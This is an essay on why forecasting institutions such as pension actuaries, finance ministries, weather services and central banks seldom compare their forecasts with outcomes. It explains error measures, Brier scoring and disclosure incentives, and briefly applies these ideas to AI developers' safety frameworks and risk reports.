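# Why forecasting institutions avoid grading themselves, and how AI developers could be made to

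## What it means to grade a forecast

Grading a forecast means comparing it with what later happened, by a stated measure, and publishing the result. Finance ministries, central banks, pension agencies and, more recently, developers of artificial intelligence (AI) all make forecasts that other people rely on for large decisions, but many of them seldom check how those forecasts turned out. Actuaries at the US Social Security Administration, which runs the country's public pension scheme, underestimated male life expectancy for 2010 in every annual report from 1982 to 2010. The agency had been forecasting since 1942, but by 2015 nobody had published a systematic comparison of its forecasts with the results.

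In *Systematic Bias and Nontransparency in US Social Security Administration Forecasts*, outside researchers Kashin, King and Soneji (2015) finally compared three decades of the agency's forecasts with the actual outcomes. The agency had underestimated how long people would live and therefore draw their pensions, so the trust funds looked healthier than they were. Congress's research service later did its own check in *Social Security* (Huston, 2023), which found that past long-range projections of the funds' finances were less accurate than short-range ones. According to a critique from the Mercatus Center, a US research institute, most private and public pension plans routinely compare each period's results with the earlier projection and trace the gap to particular assumptions, such as the interest rate.

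### Forecasts, projections and scenarios

A forecast is a statement of what will happen or how likely it is. The outturn is what happened, measured so that it can be compared with the forecast. Measuring it can take some care. Kashin and colleagues needed an outturn for life expectancy while most of the people concerned were still alive, so they used the average lifespan of a person who faced a single year's death rates at every age. They took the figures from an academic database, then repeated the work with the agency's own tables to check that the result did not depend on the source.

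Forecasters often prefer to call their work a "projection" or a "scenario" rather than a "forecast". A projection works out what would follow from a set of assumptions. The US Census Bureau warns that its projected values would occur "only if all the assumptions hold true", in a passage reprinted in ThinkAdvisor's *What if the Projections Are Wrong?* (2015). A scenario is one of several plausible pictures of the future, and the OTexts textbook chapter *Scenario forecasting* notes that each may have a low probability. The IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, says in its glossary *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages* that a projection becomes a forecast when someone brands it "most likely".

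The distinction has a real use. A contributor to Physics Today, writing about COVID-19, observed that tomorrow's snow does not depend on how people behave or what politicians debate, whereas the course of an epidemic does. A modeller who projects a number of deaths if nobody changes their habits has not been refuted when everybody stays at home. (Such a statement is a conditional forecast, one that holds only if its stated assumptions come true.)

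But the same words can also help a forecaster avoid being checked, as they did for the British Treasury after the 2016 referendum on membership of the European Union. A month before the vote, HM Treasury's *The immediate economic impact of leaving the EU* gave as its "clear central conclusion" that a vote to leave would push the economy into recession and raise unemployment by around 500,000. The finance minister's foreword called the analysis "economic facts". Britain voted to leave and the economy went on growing, according to Mould's *10 years on, how accurate were the Treasury's worst-case scenarios for Brexit?* (2026). By June 2017 the Treasury was telling the public auditor that its modelling had been a scenario-based comparison between leaving and remaining, not a forecast, according to the National Audit Office's *HM Treasury's economic analysis in the lead-up to the referendum* (2017).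 In answer to a later parliamentary question, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the HM Treasury*, the department said, "HM Treasury does not produce economic forecasts."

The officials were partly right. When the Treasury wrote that output would be 3.6% smaller, it meant smaller than if Britain had voted to remain, which nobody can measure. But anyone can check whether a recession happened within the two years the analysis covered, and a department that presents a recession as its central conclusion has made a forecast by the climate panel's test. A fair grading would also have included some good news for the Treasury. It expected sterling to fall by 12%, and the National Audit Office recorded a fall of 13% over the following year.

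The statistician William Briggs argues in *A Scenario Is A Projection Is A Forecast* (Briggs, 2014) that there is no logical difference between the three words. He reasons that every forecast depends on a model and on a guess about future conditions. If those conditions fail to arrive, that forecast lapses, but the same model implies another forecast for the conditions that did arrive, and its owners can compute that one afterwards and check it. The Treasury could have done so. In January 2018 its top official, Tom Scholar, gave members of parliament three reasons for the miss: the government took nine months to begin the exit process, the authorities stimulated the economy, and the world economy grew faster than expected (Schomberg, 2018, *UK's pre-referendum Brexit forecasts no longer valid*). Rerunning the model with those three changes would have shown how much of the error they explain.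 This requires that the model is still available and that the original assumptions were written down.

Population forecasts have been graded even when they were called "projections." The National Research Council's *Beyond Six Billion* (2000) graded the United Nations' projections of world population and found an error of 7% for the one made in 1968, the only error above 4%, and 1% for the one made in 1996.

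### Measuring the error

Error here means forecast minus outturn, so a positive error is a forecast that came in too high. Two averages do most of the work for forecasts of quantities:

mean error = (1/n) × Σ (forecast − outturn)

mean absolute error = (1/n) × Σ |forecast − outturn|

The mean error measures bias, the tendency of errors to fall on the same side. The mean absolute error ignores the sign and measures how far off the forecasts were. Suppose a finance ministry forecasts economic growth, in percent, for five years:

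| Year | Forecast | Outturn | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.5 | +0.5 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 1.9 | +0.3 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.0 | +1.4 |
| 4 | 2.3 | 2.4 | −0.1 |
| 5 | 2.1 | 1.2 | +0.9 |

The errors sum to +3.0, which gives a mean error of +0.6. The mean absolute error is 3.2 / 5 = 0.64. The two figures are close, so almost all of this ministry's inaccuracy is optimism, which can be corrected. If it had subtracted 0.6 from every forecast, its mean absolute error would have dropped to 0.44. It could not have known the exact correction in advance, but it would have learned the direction from three years of checking its forecasts.

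Neither average is enough on its own. Errors of +3 and −3, for example, have a mean of zero. The National Research Council gives as one reason why forecasts of total world population have been so accurate that the errors for individual countries partly cancel. Demographers usually divide each error by the actual value, as Keilman (1998) does, so that errors for small and large countries are on the same scale.

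An error of 0.64 also means little without a benchmark, which is usually a simple rule such as "same as last year". Over years 2 to 5 of the table, that rule has a mean absolute error of 0.98, against 0.68 for the ministry, so the ministry's economists did better on this measure. But the rule has almost no bias (+0.08, against the ministry's +0.63), and anyone who cares mainly about debt building up over many years might reasonably prefer it.

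Forecasters who give ranges should also be graded on how often the true figure falls inside them. Kashin and colleagues found that only one of the 29 ranges the Social Security actuaries gave for male life expectancy at age 65 in 2010 contained the true figure. With 90% ranges, about 26 of 29 should contain it. The comparison is a little unfair because all 29 ranges forecast the same number, so one surprise could make many of them wrong. But the true figure also fell outside the range in almost every life expectancy forecast made after 2000, for men and women, at birth and at 65, which is harder to excuse.

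### Scoring probabilities

A different measure is necessary when the forecast is itself a probability. Meteorologists got there first, after a long quarrel. When Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau took up the problem, in Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, his colleagues had been disputing how to verify forecasts for more than half a century, largely because they could not agree on a scale of goodness. The score that now carries his name is

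Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (p − x)²

where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect and lower is better. Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

If a forecaster gives each of four events a 10% chance and one of them happens, that event contributes (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 and the other three contribute 0.01 each. The total is 0.84, and dividing by four gives a Brier score of 0.21. A rival who gave each event a 25% chance gets 0.5625 plus three times 0.0625, or 0.75 in total, for a score of 0.1875, which is better because it is lower.

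The rival scored better because of calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match the frequency of events. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 20% chance, they happen about one time in five. In the example the events happened 25% of the time, so the first forecaster's 10% was off by 0.15. The square of that, 0.0225, is the gap between the two scores. The remaining 0.1875 of the first forecaster's score reflects how unpredictable the events were. Calibration is only part of skill, though. The rival gave all four events the same probability, which didn't indicate which one would happen. A forecaster who could distinguish that event from the other three would have scored better than either.

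Four events are also far too few to show that a forecaster is poorly calibrated. If the events are independent and 10% is exactly right for each, at least one will still happen about a third of the time. Judging calibration takes dozens or hundreds of forecasts, which is a good reason to keep a record of every forecast.

Squaring the error may look arbitrary, but it has a purpose. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability p and announces q instead. The score the forecaster should then expect is

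p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

and this is smallest when q equals p. Shading the number up or down can only hurt. Statisticians call a rule with this property "proper", and Yates, a psychologist who studied probability judgment, wrote that such rules are thought to discourage hedging.

The leftover term, p(1 − p), is largest for events with a 50% chance and tiny for rare ones, so a person who says 1% about things that happen 1% of the time gets a Brier score of about 0.01 with no insight. NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, therefore advises against comparing Brier scores from different samples and recommends a skill score, which measures the improvement over a standard forecast such as the past average or "no change". With the 25% rival as the standard, the first forecaster's skill is 1 − 0.21/0.1875 = −0.12, which means a Brier score 12% worse than the rival's.

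### What people mistake for grading

Instead of grading a forecast, institutions most often issue a new one. The new forecast sometimes reflects learning, but no one measures how wrong the old one was. The Social Security actuaries published new figures every year, yet they erred in the same direction on men's lifespans for 28 years. Kashin and colleagues found that the actuaries' forecasts of the 2010 birth rate got worse from one report to the next as 2010 approached.

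Auditors check whether forecasters followed a sound procedure. The National Audit Office did this for the Treasury's referendum analysis, and said it had examined systems and processes, not the assumptions or the results. The procedure was respectable. Treasury experts who had taken no part in the modelling rebuilt its outputs to look for mistakes, and a former deputy governor of the Bank of England reviewed the short-term analysis and judged its estimates reasonable. Near the end, the auditors noted that output and employment had "behaved very differently" from what the Treasury expected, but they did not quantify the difference. An audit cannot replace a grade, because a forecast can be badly wrong despite a sound procedure or accurate despite a poor one.

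An inquiry after a disaster may dig deeper than any annual scorecard, but it starts from a forecast already known to have failed. An inquiry into year 3 of the growth table would explain the error of 1.4 by whatever went wrong that year. It would have no reason to notice that the ministry was too optimistic in four years out of five, because it would not examine the smaller errors. Bias and calibration are properties of a whole record, including the uneventful years. Britain's fiscal forecaster, the Office for Budget Responsibility, works from such a record when it compares its forecasts with outturns every year, as in its *Forecast evaluation report* (2019).

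### What makes a claim gradable

Nobody can grade a claim without a date. "Unemployment will rise" can never be proved wrong, because unemployment could always rise later. The claim also needs a measurable outcome, preferably from a source named in advance, since statistical agencies revise their data and a forecaster who can choose among figures will be tempted to pick the most favorable. It needs a number, a range or a probability. Social Security's trustees wrote for several years that costs were "unlikely" to fall outside their range, and a reader cannot tell from that word whether an acceptable miss rate would be one in ten or one in a hundred.

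The last requirement is a record that the forecaster cannot alter. Printed annual reports meet it well enough, but a web page that its owner can quietly edit does not. The study of Social Security's errors relied entirely on printed reports. Outsiders who want to learn why a forecast missed also need the model and its assumptions, and the Social Security actuaries had not fully disclosed theirs.

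AI developers make forecasts in safety frameworks, risk reports and safety cases. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do about them. A risk report is the developer's periodic estimate of the risks from its models, with its reasoning. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given use. A developer that writes in any of these that a model is unlikely to cause some harm has made a forecast. No one can grade that forecast unless the developer also wrote down how unlikely the harm is, over what period, and what would count as the harm occurring.

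## Why an institution may prefer not to know its own record

Someone still has to grade the claims that meet these requirements. *Uncertain predictions* describes a survey, conducted around 2009, of 35 analysts who build forecasting models for companies and governments. Only one said he had ever tried to compare his original forecasts with the outcomes, and he kept no hard data on their accuracy. The researcher who ran the survey was probably Douglas Hubbard, a measurement consultant. In *Why risk analysis fails*, the analyst Douglas Samuelson (2011) cites "Modeling Without Measurements," an article he wrote with Hubbard, alongside Hubbard's question of why modelers rarely measure how well their models worked.

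Thirty-five is a small sample, and some clients may have kept a tally that the model builders never heard about. But if Hubbard chose the 35 at random, the share of all such analysts who check is unlikely to be above 15%. Some of the rest presumably don't check because they are busy. Economists and political scientists have also suggested that many forecasters are better off not checking.

### The price of a bad grade

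Suppose an institution must decide whether to publish a comparison of its forecasts with outturns before it knows how the comparison will look. Let p be the chance of a good record, G the gain in reputation from a good one and L the loss from a bad one. If silence costs nothing, publishing pays only when

p × G > (1 − p) × L

With p = 0.7, G = 1 and L = 3, the expected gain is 0.7 and the expected loss is 0.9. Publishing is worth −0.2, so the institution doesn't publish, even though it would probably get a good grade. The inequality is equivalent to p > L/(G + L), so here the institution would publish only if it were more than 75% sure of a good record. If a bad grade hurt nine times as much as a good one helped, it would need to be more than 90% sure.

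The argument depends on L being larger than G, and forecasters do seem to believe that it is. In 2009 the Met Office, Britain's weather service, predicted a summer fit for barbecues, but it was one of the wettest in a century. Its outlook for the next winter gave too little warning of a long cold spell. In an internal paper, which the BBC obtained and *Forecast Evaluation Not Wanted* (2011) quotes, the Met Office complained that the criticism was spreading to its short-range forecasts and climate work, where it had much more skill. It also saw a weakness in how it presented seasonal forecasts, which stayed on the website unchanged, "making us a hostage to fortune". According to the paper, the 15-day forecast avoided this problem because staff updated it every day, so "no single forecast is ever seen as 'wrong'".

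Grading also teaches forecasters about their biases and users how much margin to leave, but a flood in North Dakota shows why those benefits may not be enough to make an institution publish its record. The US National Weather Service had issued spring flood outlooks for 16 years, with an average error of 10% at the city of Grand Forks. Officials told a member of the team that investigated the 1997 flood that they had not advertised the figure because they didn't want the public to lose confidence. That year they forecast a crest of 49 feet, the city built its defenses to 51 feet, and the river reached 54. Ten percent of 49 feet is almost five feet, so the miss was close to the agency's average, and a city that knew the record would have known that two feet of margin was too little. But the benefit of publishing would have gone to the residents of Grand Forks. The inequality includes only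 what the institution itself gains and loses, so it can favor silence even when publication would be worth a great deal to everyone else.

A harder problem for the argument is that the institution need not commit itself before looking. It could grade itself in private and publish only a good result, which would be worth p × G = 0.7 and would seem to risk nothing. That would explain why records are hidden, but not why they are missing. However, an agency that publishes its errors one year will face awkward questions if it stops the next, and private records can leak, as the Met Office's paper did. Suppose that a hidden bad record does twice the damage when it comes out, a loss of 6, and let q be the chance that it comes out. The private check is then worth 0.7 − 0.3 × 6q, which is negative once q is above about 0.39. A public body that has to answer information requests and parliamentary inquiries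 might well put q higher than that.

Forecasters may also skip the check because they are sure of the answer. *Forecasting with Econometric Methods* (Armstrong, 1978) reports a survey of 21 experts in econometrics, the statistical analysis of economic data. 95% agreed that their methods gave more accurate short-term forecasts than other methods did. By the inequality, people this confident should be eager to publish, because publishing is worth +0.8 at p = 0.95. Armstrong, citing research in social psychology, instead expected them to avoid evidence against their beliefs. If that is right, some institutions have no record because nobody there thought one was needed, and concern for reputation has little to do with it.

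### Forecasts that serve to persuade

Many forecasts serve their purpose long before the outcome is known. In *It pays to be ignorant*, the economist Lant Pritchett (2002) tries to explain why governments so rarely evaluate public programs rigorously. He starts with advocates who want money for a program they believe in, and who get it if enough people think the program works. A credible estimate of the program's effect might be lower than what those people currently think, so advocates invest too little in finding out.

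In the model, an advocate faces three groups. Core supporters need little convincing. The general public pays for the program and wants to see a reasonable effect. Hard-headed economists accept only a randomized trial. The advocate can either pay for a trial or run a small pilot and spend the rest on promotion. A trial makes sense for something like vaccination, where the effect is large enough to satisfy everyone, but most programs have smaller effects. Suppose the public will fund anything that saves at least ten lives per million dollars, publicity has led people to expect fifteen, and the advocate privately thinks a trial would find six. Saving six lives may well be worth a million dollars, but the advocate still has good reason not to run the trial, because the public would not fund the program if it learned that figure.

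Pritchett's argument about programs also applies to forecasts. When a ministry announces that a tax cut will raise growth, or that a new railway will carry a certain number of passengers, it is forecasting a program's effect to get the program approved. The Treasury had only a month to persuade people with its referendum analysis. After the decision, a forecast's accuracy can no longer help persuade anyone, and comparing the forecast with what happened may embarrass the people who used it.

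Funders could discount every untested claim, and then the advocate with the best program would run a trial and take money from the others. In the model, advocates prevent this by protecting one another. An advocate who leaks a rival's poor results can expect the same treatment later, and a public quarrel might reduce support for the whole field. Advocates therefore stay silent as long as they depend on each other more than they compete.

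A missing evaluation isn't always a sign of bad faith, either. Pritchett himself later objected to development agencies' enthusiasm for randomized trials. A blogger at Oxfam recounts a lunch at which Pritchett supported judging agencies by their results but called the emphasis on trials an example of "thin accountability". The blogger worried that decades of experience no longer seemed to count as evidence. This is a fair defense for an aid agency, since a trial is a large undertaking and may miss what practitioners know. The defense is much weaker for a forecaster, who usually has both the forecast and the outcome already and can make the basic comparison by subtracting one from the other.

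### Programs, jobs and blame

Even an institution with nothing to sell may resist evaluation. In "The Self-Evaluating Organization" (1972), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky asked why most organizations fail to evaluate their own activities. He thought evaluation and organization were somewhat contradictory. People in an organization commit themselves to particular programs and to the public those programs serve, while an evaluator asks whether a program achieves its objective and must be willing to recommend a different program or even a different objective. If evaluation can end a program, its staff have reason to fear for their jobs, and they will resist even if they are honest about the program's value. In a forecasting unit, evidence of persistent bias is a reason to replace the model, and the staff who spent years building it may not welcome that.

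Staff incentives often make an institution more reluctant to examine its own record. A Boston Review article on education aid says that USAID, the US government's foreign aid agency, and the World Bank reward staff for getting programs running. They long measured performance mainly by the number of projects launched and the amount of money spent. The article adds that a good evaluation also benefits other agencies, and that the agency paying for it may ignore those benefits when deciding whether the evaluation is worth doing.

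Wildavsky worried that if an organization gave evaluation to a separate unit, people at lower levels would bear the burden of the changes it recommended, and so have a reason to obstruct it. Later researchers found that this resistance varies a good deal. *Toward the Self‐Evaluating Organization?* tested his model on public organizations, using six variables drawn from his argument, which together explained 46% of the variation in how much the organizations evaluated themselves. They evaluated themselves more where leaders supported it and employees took part, and less where many sub-units ran evaluations at the same time. The study doesn't establish whether leaders' support leads to more evaluation, because organizations that already evaluate themselves may choose leaders who favor it. But it is evidence against the claim that organizations as such cannot examine themselves. Wildavsky himself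 concluded only that a little more evaluation is better than a little less.

In "The Politics of Blame Avoidance" (1986), the political scientist R. Kent Weaver argued that politicians care more about avoiding blame than getting credit, because voters are more sensitive to losses than to gains. That would explain why L is larger than G. Fear of personal blame also gives officials a reason to prefer that no record exists. To blame someone for a bad forecast, critics have to establish who made it, how wrong it was and how long the problem had been going on, and a published table of errors shows all three. Samuelson lists unclear responsibility among the common elements of failures as different as Hurricane Katrina, the BP oil spill and the financial crisis. An AI developer that has promised costly precautions once its models reach a certain level of ability has a similar reason to avoid declaring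 that they have reached it.

A record can also protect the institution that keeps it. An agency that can show an inquiry twenty years of small errors can present a large one as an exception. This is probably the best selfish reason to grade forecasts, but it is weaker for a minister or agency head who may serve only a few years, because the embarrassment of publishing comes right away and the protection may go to a successor. And if every other forecaster missed the same recession, officials don't need a record to defend themselves, because they can say that nobody saw it coming.

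### Users who do not ask

The economist Robin Hanson argued in *Who Cares About Forecast Accuracy?* (Cato Unbound, 2011) that the people who use forecasts mostly don't insist on seeing how accurate past ones were, because they want forecasts for other reasons. Forecasters then supply whatever their users reward, and nobody pays for the grading. An institution's reluctance to know its own record would matter less if its users insisted on seeing it.

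Hanson tried to sell companies internal prediction markets, in which employees forecast things like sales or the date a project will finish. The companies usually accepted that the forecasts would be cheap and more accurate, but usually still weren't interested. A reporter told him that a large media company in Washington had dropped a project to collect pundits' track records, supposedly because readers didn't care. Hanson thinks readers want pundits to be entertaining and quotable, and enjoy associating themselves with somebody impressive.

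Managers have more practical motives. A team tends to work harder when its deadline seems neither safe nor hopeless, and an accurate probability could spoil that impression. A large project also needs a coalition of supporters, who may leave if a late forecast looks bad. And managers dislike creating a record that respected people had doubts, because a failed project often leads to a search for scapegoats. This is Weaver's point applied to companies.

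Hanson's evidence is mostly anecdotal, and some of it comes from trying to sell a product that people may have rejected for other reasons. There is some support elsewhere. Institutional Investor's *Does Anyone Care About Year Ahead Outlooks* quotes Richard Familetti, an investment chief who reads banks' annual outlooks more for their main themes and big ideas than for their bond yield forecasts. *Analysis Placebos* (2009), an article by Hubbard and Samuelson for INFORMS, a professional society of analysts, describes a 2007 experiment in which teams chose which applicants a college should admit. The researchers already knew the best choices. Teams that used the analytic hierarchy process, a popular method for scoring options, chose no better than the others, and in some cases worse. But they were more satisfied with the result, and users who feel that a method works have little reason to ask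 for a test.

Brown, Call and colleagues (2013), in *Inside the “Black Box” of Sell-Side Financial Analysts*, asked 365 financial analysts who publish research for brokers' clients what determined their pay. The most important factor was industry knowledge, which the analysts also rated as the most important input to their earnings forecasts. The survey therefore doesn't show that clients are indifferent to accuracy, because they could be paying for industry knowledge that makes forecasts more accurate.

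Some users, such as traders and insurers, do care about a forecaster's record and have good reason to check it, because they lose money on bad forecasts. But a bank that has worked out which forecasters to trust gains nothing by telling its competitors, so its checking may never produce a public grade. Users of official forecasts often have no alternative. A legislature that has to write its budget around the finance ministry's growth forecast, for example, can't switch to another supplier.

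Recording forecasts is already easy, so Hanson's proposed remedy is a social norm of thinking less of people whose forecasts turn out badly. He compares it to punctuality, which becomes normal in places where people remember who was late. He would also like bets to be legal and respectable, since a bet forces both sides to define their disagreement and leaves a clear record of who was right.

### Why silence does not give forecasters away

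The inequality assumed that silence carries no penalty. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published an argument that the penalty should be large. They were writing about sellers who know the quality of their goods, but the reasoning also applies to forecasters. Suppose forecasters' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each forecaster knows its own score and can publish it, truthfully and for free. Readers assume that anyone who stays silent has the average score of the silent group.

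1. If nobody publishes, readers credit everyone with 50. Every forecaster above 50 gains by publishing, and does so.
2. The silent forecasters now range from 0 to 50, so readers credit them with 25. Everyone above 25 publishes.
3. The average of the silent group falls to 12.5, then to 6.25, and so on, until only the very worst forecaster has no reason to publish.

Economists call this unraveling. A little suspicion is enough to change the earlier result. If readers mark down a silent institution by an amount S, publishing is the better choice whenever p × G − (1 − p) × L is greater than −S. With the same numbers as before, this is true for any S above 0.2. Many institutions still stay silent, so at least some of the argument's conditions must fail.

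The most important failure is probably that many institutions don't know their own scores. Let u be the share that have never graded themselves. They stay silent because they have nothing to publish, and their average score is 50. Institutions that do know their scores publish only above some cut-off t, and those below it hide among the ignorant. At the cut-off, publishing must be worth exactly as much as silence, so t equals the average score of the whole silent group:

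t = [u × 50 + (1 − u) × (t/100) × (t/2)] / [u + (1 − u) × (t/100)]

The solution is t = 100 × √u / (1 + √u). If half of the institutions have never checked, t is about 41. Institutions that know they score below 41 stay silent, readers credit them with 41, and the unraveling stops there. If 34 out of 35 have never checked, as in the survey of model builders, the cut-off is 49.6, so an average institution loses almost nothing by staying silent. Ignorance therefore partly sustains itself, because an institution with a bad record is safer when most others have no record.

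For an institution's silence about its record to count against it, readers also have to notice it. For seven decades, no one published a check of the Social Security actuaries' forecasts, and few people seem to have concluded that the actuaries were hiding something. Even a suspicious reader can't do much without another forecaster to turn to, which protects any ministry that produces the official forecast.

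Readers must also be able to believe the published score. The ministry in the previous section's growth table could truthfully announce that it had beaten the "same as last year" rule on mean absolute error and leave out its bias of +0.6. If readers can't tell a complete grade from a flattering selection, they have little reason to give credit for either. Finally, unraveling requires readers to respond in proportion and treat a forecaster who publishes a 60 as a 60. If the press treats every miss as a scandal, as the Met Office's executives evidently thought theirs did, a forecaster with a decent record may do better to say nothing.

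Withholding its record helps an institution least when users can see the outcomes for themselves. Anyone who plans a picnic around tomorrow's weather forecast finds out by tomorrow evening whether it was right. *Forecast Evaluation Not Wanted* suggests that this constant checking helps explain why weather forecasters have fully accepted evaluation and climate forecasters have not. Outsiders can also compile the record, as Kashin and colleagues did for Social Security. This takes longer, but it lets readers learn how accurate the forecasts were even if the institution still refuses to evaluate them.

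### How grading can distort forecasts

Forecasters who know that somebody will judge them may change what they report. The Brier score encourages honesty from a forecaster who wants the best expected score. But many forecasters want to get hired or become famous, and an honest report may not be the best way to do either.

*Evaluating Strategic Forecasters* (Deb, Pai and Said, 2018) models a politician who watches an election forecaster during one campaign and then decides whether to hire him for her own. The forecaster knows whether he is good or bad, but she doesn't. In each period he privately receives a hint about who will win, and a good forecaster's hints are right more often. He then tells her what the hint was, truthfully or not. He only cares about getting the job.

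Suppose that a good forecaster's hints are right 90% of the time and a bad one's 60%. If the politician could see the hints herself, she could learn a lot from their consistency, because three hints would all agree 73% of the time for a good forecaster and only 28% of the time for a bad one. But she sees only what he reports, and a bad forecaster can report three matching hints whatever he actually received, so she can't use consistency to tell them apart. Rewarding consistency could even do harm, because it encourages forecasters to stick to their first answer when the evidence changes.

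Deb and colleagues prove that her best rule, if she doesn't make the decision partly by lottery, is to ask for a single prediction at a well-chosen time and hire him only if it comes true. The forecaster then does best by naming the candidate he really thinks will win. The timing matters because a bad forecaster eventually learns the answer too. The figures below are for forecasters who follow the majority of their hints, in a race where the candidate favored by the evidence always wins:

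| Hints received | Good forecaster right | Bad forecaster right | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 60.0% | 30.0 |
| 3 | 97.2% | 64.8% | 32.4 |
| 5 | 99.1% | 68.3% | 30.9 |
| 101 | almost 100% | about 98% | about 2 |

The politician should ask for the prediction after the third hint. She then gets an honest answer but misses whatever the forecaster learns later. A single prediction is also weak evidence of anyone's skill. The model covers one hiring decision and an event with two possible outcomes, so it doesn't show that a finance ministry should be graded on one forecast. It does give a reason to decide in advance which of a ministry's many updates will count toward its grade.

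Competition between forecasters creates a different problem. If thirty economists expect growth of 2%, another who forecasts 2% will never stand out, while one who forecasts 3.5% will usually be wrong but will occasionally be the only one who was right. In *Biased Surveys*, Gemmi and Valchev (2023) looked for the effects of this incentive in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly US survey with around 40 participants. The survey is anonymous, but participants generally submit the same figures they give to surveys that print their names. The participants reacted too little to information everyone could see, such as the previous survey's average, and too much to their own information. Forecasters would behave this way if they wanted to be right when everyone else was wrong.

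The researchers then ran the same test on forecasts by the staff of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, and found no such pattern. These staff write for internal use, and their figures come out only after five years. They may differ from commercial forecasters in other ways too, so this comparison can't show on its own that competition is responsible. But the survey's participants neglected the previous average even more than they neglected ordinary economic data. This makes competition a more likely explanation, because the average is the only public information that shows what other forecasters are predicting.

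Gemmi and Valchev estimate that the survey's average is 30% to 100% more precise than it would be if everyone reported their true beliefs, because individual exaggerations cancel out. An institution that issues the only official forecast doesn't get this benefit, since there are no other forecasts to offset its exaggerations. Its forecasters can also respond to grading by making vaguer statements.

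The Federal Reserve's five-year delay in publishing its staff's forecasts may be part of the reason they are candid. Such a delay would matter little for long-range forecasts, because their outcomes take years to arrive anyway. But for a forecast of next year's growth, users would have to wait about four years after it could have been graded.

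## Reasons given for not grading, and which hold up

Institutions usually say that grading their forecasts would be unfair, for example because policy changed after they made the forecast. They seldom say publicly that they fear a bad grade. Many of their objections are true but incomplete, and some can be tested with simple arithmetic.

### The policy changed

Many official forecasts assume that policy will not change. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2026), which makes budget projections for the US Congress, must by law leave out future changes in legislation. If Congress then cuts taxes, revenue will fall short of the projection, but that is not the forecasters' fault. As with the Treasury's referendum analysis, the remedy is to rerun the model with the actual policy and grade the remaining error.

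Suppose a finance ministry forecasts that an oil tax will raise $30 billion, from a 30% rate on sales of $100 billion. Parliament later cuts the rate to 24%, the oil price falls by an eighth, and the tax raises $20 billion. The ministry can split the error of 10 by correcting one assumption at a time:

| Run of the model | Revenue ($ billion) | Error explained |
|---|---|---|
| Original forecast | 30 | |
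| With the actual tax rate | 24 | 6 |
| With the actual tax rate and oil price | 21 | 3 |
| Outturn | 20 | 1 |

The last 1 comes from the model, which perhaps predicted that companies would pump more oil than they did. The ministry should answer for an error of 4, not 1, because it chose its own assumption about the oil price. If the law had required it to use prices from the futures market, it would be fair to hold it responsible for only 1.

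The split also depends on the order of the corrections. If the ministry corrects the oil price first, the price accounts for 3.75 and the tax cut for only 5.25, so the ministry has to answer for 4.75. It should therefore choose the order before it knows the result. Britain's fiscal forecaster splits its errors in a similar way.

CBO adjusts its old projections for later laws using the cost estimates it gave Congress at the time, so if it underestimated the cost of a tax cut, that mistake still counts against it. The tariffs of 2025 were a harder case, because the administration raised them without new legislation. Customs duties brought in $195 billion, more than twice what CBO had projected in January. CBO had not tried to predict the change, but by convention it counts the effects of such actions as errors, since they can be hard to separate from other effects. It reported that its January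 projection overstated the deficit by $101 billion with customs duties included and understated it by $13 billion with them excluded. The second comparison is rough, because tariffs also affect other taxes, but it is much closer to a test of what CBO was trying to forecast.

Sometimes the old model no longer runs. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, worked around this for 17 projections of global warming, the oldest from 1970. Ten of the 17 projected a temperature rise consistent with observations. But the modellers had needed to guess future emissions, so the researchers also compared how much each model warmed for a given amount of extra heating from human causes, which they could calculate from published figures. On this measure, 14 were consistent with observations.

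Five projections that had missed now passed, but one that had looked right failed. Several models from the 1970s were too sensitive because they ignored the time oceans take to warm up, and they assumed too little heating because they left out every influence except carbon dioxide. The two errors roughly cancelled out. Howerton and Lessler (2025), in *Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds*, warn about this problem, in which a badly calibrated model appears to match events almost perfectly. An institution that uses changed policy as a defense should therefore apply the correction to its successful forecasts as well as its failed ones.

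Howerton and Lessler also point out that modellers who rerun a model already know what happened, and may have an incentive to use that knowledge. They suggest building in advance a simple stand-in that shows what the model would project under any assumption.

An institution might also blame an assumption that never affected its forecast. A Federal Reserve staff paper, *Evaluating the conditionality of judgmental forecasts* (2019), proposes testing whether the rest of the forecast changes as it should when forecasters revise the assumption. If a ministry has revised its interest rate assumption ten times without changing its growth forecast, it can't blame interest rates when growth falls short.

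Central banks could avoid much of the problem by also publishing what they expect to happen, including to their own interest rates. Faust and Leeper recommend this in *Forecasts and Inflation Reports* because readers can hardly work out a bank's real expectations from its conditional forecasts. If a bank doesn't want to reveal its plans, *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) recommends using the interest rates that the bank's own model implies, instead of an assumption that may be inappropriate.

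### Nobody could have foreseen the shock

In August 2021 the Bank of England's forecast implied inflation of about 2.6% at the end of 2022. It reached 10.8%, largely because energy prices soared around the time of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Nobody should expect a central bank's economists to predict the date of an invasion, but the Bank's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) asks how much of the 8.2-percentage-point error the shock explains.

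Staff put the actual energy prices into the forecast, and this accounted for about 4 points. Higher export prices among Britain's trading partners explained almost 1 more under the Bank's usual assumptions. Staff attribute a further 2 points to the same export prices, because companies passed on the cost faster and more fully than usual. The Bank counts these 2 points among the global factors, but they are also a model error, since the model assumed a slower and weaker effect. For the energy calculation, staff also used a newer model that treats energy better, so we can't infer from the 4 points what the 2021 model would have forecast with the right energy prices.

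The shock is a much worse excuse for the later errors. For forecasts made since mid-2021, inflation two years later was on average nearly 2 percentage points higher than predicted. This time staff put the actual energy prices, interest rates and other outside assumptions into the models the Bank had used for each forecast, but this explained little of the error. For several of those forecasts, energy prices fell faster than the Bank had assumed, which should have made inflation lower than predicted. The Bank thinks a more likely cause is that high inflation raised wages, which then raised prices again.

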